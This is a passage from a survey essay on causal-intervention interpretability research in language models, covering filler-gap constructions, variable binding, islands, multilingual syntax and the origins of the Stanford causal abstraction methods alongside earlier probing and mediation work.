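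*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) tested a claim with more theory behind it. In "I wonder what the lion ate", "what" is the object of "ate" but comes several words before it. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place after "ate" the gap. Many kinds of sentence have this form, and linguistic theories largely agree that they share underlying structure. The study used seven of them, each paired with a similar sentence that has no gap. The arrow marks the continuation a network should expect.

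| Construction | With a gap | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded question ("know") | I know who the man liked → . | I know that the man liked → him |
| Embedded question ("wonder") | I wonder who the man liked → . | I wonder if the man liked → him |
| Direct question | Who did the man like → ? | Did the man like → him |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked → was | The boy and the man liked → him |
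| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked → . | It was clear that the man liked → the boy |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked → was | That the man liked → it |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked → . | Actually, the man liked → the boy |

They trained a direction on some constructions and used it on others. They might learn a direction from embedded questions, then swap values along it in "It was clear that the man liked" and see whether the network now expected a full stop. If so, the network represents the gap in the same way in both constructions. One control was subject-verb agreement, which also links distant words but involves no gap. The other used pairs of verbs such as "ran" and "liked", which call for the same continuations ("." or "him") for a different reason. This second control guards against a direction that merely encodes "expect a full stop".

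In single-clause sentences, the directions worked significantly better on constructions left out of their training than on either control, at every position in the sentence. This is good evidence that Pythia reuses something across the seven constructions. But transfer was weaker when one sentence asked about a person ("who") and the other about a thing ("what"), even within a single construction, and that difference plays no role in the usual accounts of these sentences. Directions learned from short sentences also lost much of their effect in the middle of two-clause sentences.

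Directions found in frequent constructions tended to transfer to other constructions, and rare constructions tended to benefit from this transfer. Relative clauses and topicalization were exceptions. Boguraev and co-authors attribute both exceptions to how little these two resemble the other constructions. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and it rests on only seven constructions.

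The swaps change only whether the network predicts a gap. They don't test whether it connects the gap with the right phrase, a connection that any theory of these sentences has to explain.

### Following a variable through a program

Cognitive scientists have long argued about whether neural networks can bind variables, that is, attach a value to a name and look it up later. Critics such as Gary Marcus held, much as Fodor and Pylyshyn had, that a network which managed this would merely be implementing a symbolic machine. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 37.8 million weights on the problem and examined it as it learned. (This is Yiwei Wu, not the Zhengxuan Wu of the Alpaca study.)

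Each program has 17 lines. A shortened one might read b = 8, q = b, z = q, followed by a request for the value of z. The answer is at the end of a chain of one to four assignments, and other chains in the program serve as distractions. The network's accuracy rose in jumps:

- For the first 800 training steps it learned only to answer with a digit, and got about 12% right.
- It then jumped to 56% by relying on shortcuts, mainly answering with the number on the first line. Long chains often begin there.
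- Late in training it learned to follow chains, and reached over 99.9% on new programs of the same kind.

To see how the network follows these chains, the researchers changed the number at the start of one, say from 8 to 3, and recorded the network's states. They then inserted these states, one at a time, into the network's run on the original program. If inserting a state changed the answer to 3, that state carried the value. The value moved along the chain from layer to layer, from the end of "b = 8" to the end of "q = b" and then to the request. One attention head, a component that moves information between words, handled both the second and the third step, which suggests a general procedure. The network added this procedure to its old shortcut, which it still used when the answer was on the first line.

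The researchers also found 10 directions that carried numbers and 26 that carried variable names. Swaps along the number directions had the intended effect 92.17% of the time, and swaps along the variable-name directions did so 87.08% of the time.

The question came from cognitive science and the task from programming. The researchers also did not fully specify the algorithm in advance. They traced one value and then described its route. A hypothesis written beforehand would probably have left out the shortcut.

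### When no single algorithm fits

Since 2021, the Stanford group has explained its method with an imaginary network that adds three numbers. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained a real network, GPT-2 Small, to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. They then searched each of its 12 layers for representations of the separate numbers, each partial sum and the total.

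GPT-2 kept $x$, $y$ and $z$ separate up to layer 4, and only their total remained by layer 11. In the layers between, every partial sum matched to some degree but none matched fully, so the imaginary network's clean intermediate step never appeared. The best match was $x + y$, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and can combine $x$ with $y$ before it reaches $z$.

A hypothesis that passes 70% of swaps could be mostly right or thoroughly misleading. Pîslar and her co-authors propose that a network may use different procedures for different inputs, so they combine several causal models into one. In their example, the combined model stores $x + y$ if $x$ is at most 3, $y + z$ if $x$ is between 4 and 6, and $x + y + z$ otherwise. For 2 + 5 + 4 it stores 7, for 5 + 2 + 4 it stores 6, and for 8 + 2 + 4 it stores 14.

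A model that stores only the total always passes, because it doesn't describe how the network adds. The researchers therefore measure a hypothesis in two ways. *Faithfulness* is its interchange intervention accuracy, and *strength* is the share of inputs that it assigns to a model with some real internal step. To build a combined model, they test every pair of inputs under every candidate. For each candidate, they collect the inputs that agree best with one another, stopping when accuracy would fall below a chosen level. They keep the largest group and repeat the process with the remaining inputs.

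They also tried this on 64 formulas such as "not (not X and Y)". A network could evaluate such a formula from the inside out, or first use De Morgan's laws to rewrite it as "X or not Y". When perfect faithfulness was required, some single models covered at most half of the formulas, while combinations of two covered 75% or 88%.

These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. The researchers choose each group using the same swaps that then score it, and they count only swaps between inputs in the same group. The groups are also lists of inputs with no rule for membership, so they don't predict how the network will treat a new input. The perfectly matching groups of 2020 and 2021 had the same weakness.

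The candidate hypotheses all came from school arithmetic and elementary logic, and none required a theory of meaning. Even for addition, they were too neat to describe accurately how a language model computes the answer.

### What has come back to linguistics?

In 2018 Potts urged linguists to take neural networks seriously as theories of meaning. Researchers now hope that studies of the internals of networks will teach linguists something about grammar. None of these studies has yet changed an accepted claim about human language, but some have produced hypotheses that linguists could test.

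The most specific hypothesis concerns the word "and". "I know what she hates art and loves" sounds wrong, and in 1967 the linguist John Ross proposed a general constraint against taking a filler, such as "what", from only one of two phrases joined by a conjunction such as "and". Linguists call places that block fillers *islands*. Yet "I know what she looked down and saw" is fine. In a 2025 study by Abigail Fergus and colleagues, 442 people rated 46 such phrases, and their ratings varied by degrees.

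In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) tested 25 language models on 33 of these phrases. How strongly a model predicted a gap correlated with the human ratings (0.54 to 0.80, depending on the model). They then learned a direction from ordinary questions and applied it to the coordinated phrases. The direction worked better when the model predicted a gap more strongly, so the models seem to use their usual gap mechanism and block it to varying degrees.

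To find what causes the blocking, Boguraev and Mahowald learned directions that separate eight acceptable phrases from eight unacceptable ones. They ran 100,000 short pieces of text from old books through GPT-2 and looked at which ones fell at each end of one such direction at the word "and". Near the acceptable end were "crept up and stolen" and "look up and see", along with words such as "to" and "for". Near the other end were "meat and bread" and "books and papers", along with "or" and "nor". They hypothesize that "and" itself differs, linking steps of a single event in the acceptable phrases and simply joining two things in the unacceptable ones.

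The idea has precedents in Ross, who thought that the acceptable cases were not true coordinations, and Andrew Kehler, who argued in 2002 that acceptability depends on how the two events are related. The new claim is that the difference is one of degree and is part of the meaning of "and". A simpler explanation is that the direction records whether a noun comes just before "and". Unacceptable phrases such as "drank whiskey and played" tend to have one there, while acceptable ones such as "looked down and saw" do not. A direction like this would also put "meat and bread" at the unacceptable end. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out such surface differences, and a simple classifier that saw only the first verb phrase sorted all 16 phrases correctly. They suggest experiments on whether people process the two uses of "and" differently, but have not run them.

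In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 15 languages and four models. They studied subject-verb agreement, the gender of pronouns, and questions with gaps. A direction learned in one language usually worked in others, and better than on the controls. Transfer was strongest between languages with similar grammars, and language family explained less. Languages closer to the group's average grammar shared more with the others, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.85 based on only 7 to 13 languages. This suggests a prediction that, in bilingual people, hearing a structure in one language should prime it more strongly in the other where the models show more transfer.

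A direction that transfers may not reveal the whole mechanism. As Boguraev and colleagues point out, English has singular and plural, while Arabic also has a dual for two things. Poor transfer between the two languages might hint at the dual, but the method would not show how a network represents it.

### From networks to people

Linguists disagree about whether any of this bears on human language. Steven Piantadosi argued in 2023 that language models refute Noam Chomsky's approach, and Roni Katzir replied that the models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition. Islands are central to the dispute because children hear plenty of questions with gaps but, on the usual view, very little evidence of which gaps are impossible, so many linguists have concluded that some knowledge of grammar must be innate. A network that learned islands from text alone would weaken that argument, but ordinary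 language models are trained on far more words than any child hears.

Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, repeated part of the filler-gap study on a small model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child takes in by the age of 12. They compared direct questions, which are common, with topicalization ("This robot, the student made"), which children almost never hear. These are the scores at the end of training:

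| Direction learned from | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalization |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalization | 7.82 | 9.79 |

The constructions share some of the mechanism, but each also has much of its own. Transfer was stronger from the rare construction to the common one, contrary to the researchers' prediction and the 2025 frequency pattern. After 10 million words, comparable to the input of a child between two and five, scores were only about 3, whereas children show sensitivity to these dependencies at around 18 months. Desai and Nair conclude that children need built-in expectations specific to language.

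The experiment shows that this network learns more slowly than children, but it doesn't identify what the network lacks. Desai and Nair acknowledge that children also hear speech, see what people are talking about and take part in conversations. Another network design might learn faster from the same text.

Interventions do help with the older difficulty in linguistics of separating competence, the knowledge a speaker has, from performance, what the speaker manages to do with it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, argue that the distinction also applies to networks, which can score well without having an ability or make mistakes despite having it. They therefore want researchers to study mechanisms as well as scores. The results so far are mixed. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of 140 mechanistic papers, notes that the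 few critical ones point to reliance on surface patterns more than on abstract rules.

Even a complete account of the network would not settle how to interpret the uneven transfer. The network may have learned human grammar imperfectly, in which case its sensitivity to "who" and "what" is a flaw in the model. Or, as Boguraev and colleagues suggest, the categories may be fuzzy in people too, since nearly every theory of syntax allows exceptions and speakers make errors. The sensitivity would then be a discovery about English. Only experiments on people can decide between these interpretations.

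## Which parts of the research program came from elsewhere?

Between 2016 and 2020, two other groups looked inside neural networks in similar ways. Each started from only one of the two traditions and arrived at part of the Stanford method. Researchers in Amsterdam began with compositional meaning, and a group based mainly at Harvard began with Pearl's theory of causation.

### An algorithm as the hypothesis

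Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, trained networks to work out sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). They used arithmetic as a small language, in which the meaning of an expression is its value, because it has nested brackets but none of the ambiguity and idioms of English. The three worked at the ILLC in Amsterdam, where Icard had studied.

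Some of their networks read an expression one symbol at a time. The researchers wrote down two algorithms that such a network might follow. The *recursive* algorithm works out each bracket separately and stores the unfinished results outside it. The *cumulative* algorithm keeps a single running total and changes the sign of later numbers where the brackets require it. For the expression above, the two algorithms hold different values along the way:

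| Number just read | Recursive | Cumulative |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| 3 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| 7 | −1 + 7 = 6 | 6 − 7 = −1 |

When the last bracket closes, the recursive algorithm subtracts 6 from the stored 5 and gets −1, the same answer as the cumulative algorithm. Since the answers don't distinguish the two algorithms, Hupkes and colleagues trained linear probes, which they called diagnostic classifiers, to predict each algorithm's running value from a network's 15 activations. On 5,000 expressions of nine numbers each, the predictions correlated with the true values at 0.95 for the cumulative algorithm and 0.52 for the recursive one.

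The probes did badly on expressions such as 5 − (2 − (3 − 7)), which should have been easy. All the brackets close at the end, so the cumulative algorithm never has to go back to an earlier sign. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network only roughly follows this algorithm. As with any probe, their results don't show that the network uses the running total.

Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they were following this work when they used probes to check whether BERT stores the same information as a symbolic algorithm. (Their reference list gives a different 2018 paper by Hupkes, but their description fits the arithmetic study.) The Amsterdam group had also borrowed from Stanford. It trained some of its networks to compare two expressions, a setup it adapted from Bowman, Potts and Manning's work on entailment.

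Researchers were comparing neural networks with procedures before Stanford's interpretability work began. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey by researchers outside Stanford, traces the practice to 1986, when Rumelhart and his colleagues inspected every weight and activation of small networks to see whether they had learned the procedure a person would expect. In the 1990s, others extracted rules and decision trees from trained networks, until the networks grew too large for the rules to be readable. The idea of treating an algorithm as a hypothesis about a network therefore did not originate at Stanford. Stanford's own contribution was to take the algorithm from a logic of entailment between English sentences.

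### From reading states to changing them

The next Amsterdam study, *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, including Hupkes and Zuidema, 2018), went beyond probes. It examined a language model that often chose the wrong verb form when other nouns came between the verb and its subject. The researchers trained a separate probe at each position in the sentence to predict from the model's state whether the verb should be singular or plural. They then tested each probe at all the other positions, a technique from cognitive neuroscience. In sentences the model got wrong, the information about number was often already corrupted at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared.

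The researchers paused the model just after the subject and checked the probe's prediction. If it was wrong, they moved the activations a small step in the direction that would reduce the probe's error, then ran the model on the rest of the sentence. For "An official estimate issued in 2003 …", the model had originally given "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". After the adjustment, it gave "suggests" a clearly higher probability. Across the test set, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences with the same grammar.

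These gains are less impressive than they look. The model corrected about 3 of the 41 ordinary sentences in the test set and 18 of the 369 nonsense ones. The researchers also gave the probe the right answer for each sentence. Still, the adjustment could help only if the model used the activations the probe had picked out, so the gains are good evidence that this probe had found more than a coincidence.

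Giulianelli and colleagues wanted to show the "causal role" of the representations they had found, but they cited no theory of causation. They pushed the state towards whatever the probe counted as "singular" or "plural", rather than swapping states between inputs. They also had no algorithm that predicted anything beyond the correct verb.

Other researchers had already changed activations for similar reasons. According to Mueller and colleagues, David Bau and co-authors switched individual neurons on and off in image-generating networks and so confirmed which ones produced trees or windows.

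### Mediation analysis and gender bias

The swap appears in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020). The paper takes its method from Pearl's 2001 work on direct and indirect effects. In one of the method's standard examples, a drug affects a patient's health directly but also causes headaches. The patient takes aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin has its own effect on the patient's health. Aspirin is a *mediator*, and the analysis separates the effect that passes through it from the rest. The paper treats the parts of a language model as mediators between the model's input and output.

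They used the method to study gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The *total effect* of changing the word is the proportional change in the ratio:

$$\frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 93.$$

To measure a neuron's *indirect effect*, they kept the sentence about the nurse and gave that neuron alone the value it had in the sentence about the man. In an invented example, if this raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.21, the indirect effect would be 0.5. To measure the *direct effect*, they changed the word to "man" but held the neuron at its value for "nurse".

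Seventeen sentence patterns and 169 professions gave 2,873 examples. In GPT-2 Small, the average total effect was 112, compared with 0.12 in a copy with random weights. Changing 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of changing all of them, and more than half of those neurons were in the word embeddings (the vectors the model starts with) and the first layer. But the neurons had to change together, since their separate indirect effects added up to only 4.0.

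Vig and colleagues also studied attention heads, using sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which might continue with "was caring" or "was screaming". They changed "she" to "he" and swapped the heads' attention weights, which determine how strongly each word draws on the others. Ten of the 144 heads matched the effect of all 144, and the heads' separate effects roughly added up to their combined effect.

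### How much does it matter, and what does it do?

A neuron's indirect effect measures how much the neuron matters. The Stanford researchers instead ask whether a state plays the role of a particular variable. In the network that adds three numbers, a location that holds the sum of the first two and a location that holds the total matter by similar amounts. A researcher can tell them apart only by working out beforehand what output each hypothesis predicts.

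In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues redescribed mediation analysis as abstraction in which the high-level model is a three-variable chain from input to mediator to output. The mediator need not stand for anything a person would recognise, such as a partial sum or an entailment.

Asking how much a part matters has the advantage of not requiring a hypothesis. Researchers can test every neuron or head to see which ones have an effect. Mueller and colleagues warn that methods like distributed alignment search work only if researchers have already guessed the mechanism, and they give an example in which the obvious guess was wrong. Kenneth Li and colleagues assumed that a network trained on the board game Othello kept track of which squares were black and white. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that it instead kept track of "my pieces" and "my opponent's pieces", which swap colours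 every turn.

The mediation study and the Stanford study of BERT and "not" both used the swap, and both appeared in April 2020. Geiger, Richardson and Potts cite the mediation study in the Stanford paper, but Vig and his co-authors do not mention the Stanford work in their review of earlier interventions. In 2023, Geiger and colleagues cited both papers for the operation and noted that it is also called activation patching. These citations rule out calling the swap a Stanford invention, but they can't show whether Geiger, Richardson and Potts had thought of it before they read the mediation study.

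The two groups used the intervention differently. Vig and his co-authors always took the new state from the same sentence with one word changed, so they could measure what that word contributed. Geiger, Richardson and Potts took it from any other example in their dataset, which they could do because their algorithm predicted the answer for every pair. These predictions appear to be their own addition, since none of the earlier interventions that either group cites includes them.

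### The formal criterion

The definitions of abstraction came from outside Stanford, so the remaining question is who first applied them to neural networks. Zhang (2024), in *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*, credits Geiger and his co-authors with the first such study aimed at interpretability. This is weak evidence that they were first, because Zhang's account of the study mixes the 2021 method with distributed alignment search, which came two years later.

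Geiger and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Chalupka and his Caltech co-authors as an earlier use of causal abstraction on deep learning models. That work sorted images by their effect on a system's response, so its high-level variable summarised the input. The 2021 Stanford paper applied the theory to the steps between input and output, and judging by these citations, it seems to have been the first to do so. More narrowly, Geiger and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, only they, Vig's group and a group led by Yanai Elazar had built a general method on interventions inside a network.

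### What cognitive science supplied

Marr's algorithmic level is the most visible idea the program took from cognitive science, but Stanford wasn't alone in using it. Hupkes and colleagues also cited Marr to say what kind of claim they were making about a network.

The first test of distributed alignment search drew on cognitive science. Psychologists had long used the nested equality task to study reasoning about relations, and the algorithm that fitted the network best is one that Geiger and colleagues describe as widely assumed in cognitive science. A hypothesis about minds thus supplied the algorithm to compare with the network, as natural logic had in the experiments on sentences. The method's use of rotation also has a source in cognitive science. In 1986 Smolensky proposed that a network's activations might make sense only along axes that don't line up with single neurons, and the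 2023 paper credits him with this "key insight".

The group's interest in psychology predates the psychologist Noah Goodman, who joined its papers in 2022. The 2020 paper already cites Marr and takes its account of systematicity from Fodor and Pylyshyn. Goodman may have contributed to this turn towards psychology, and he is a co-author of distributed alignment search, but lists of authors don't show who had which idea.

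### The search

Others had again done part of the work before the Stanford researchers replaced their location-by-location search with gradient descent. In 2018, Giulianelli and his co-authors used gradients to change a state, though not to find one. In 2020, Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes to find the directions that best predict a concept and removed those directions from the activations, repeating this until a linear probe could no longer recover the concept. Elazar's group used this method to test whether a language model relied on the concept.

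Researchers were also using gradient descent to select parts of a network before 2023. Mueller and colleagues describe *subnetwork probing*, a 2021 method that learns which components to keep and which to switch off. It chooses among existing components, whereas distributed alignment search can find a direction that runs across many neurons. The removal methods also learned directions, but they learned them from labels for the concept.

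Distributed alignment search trains a direction so that a swap along it has the effect that an algorithm predicts. Mueller and his co-authors name no earlier method that learns a direction this way. Their survey is a useful check on Stanford's priority because none of its 13 authors was at Stanford, and one of them, Yonatan Belinkov, co-wrote the mediation study. Other researchers already used gradient descent and learned directions, but the evidence supports Stanford's priority for learning the direction from an algorithm's predictions.
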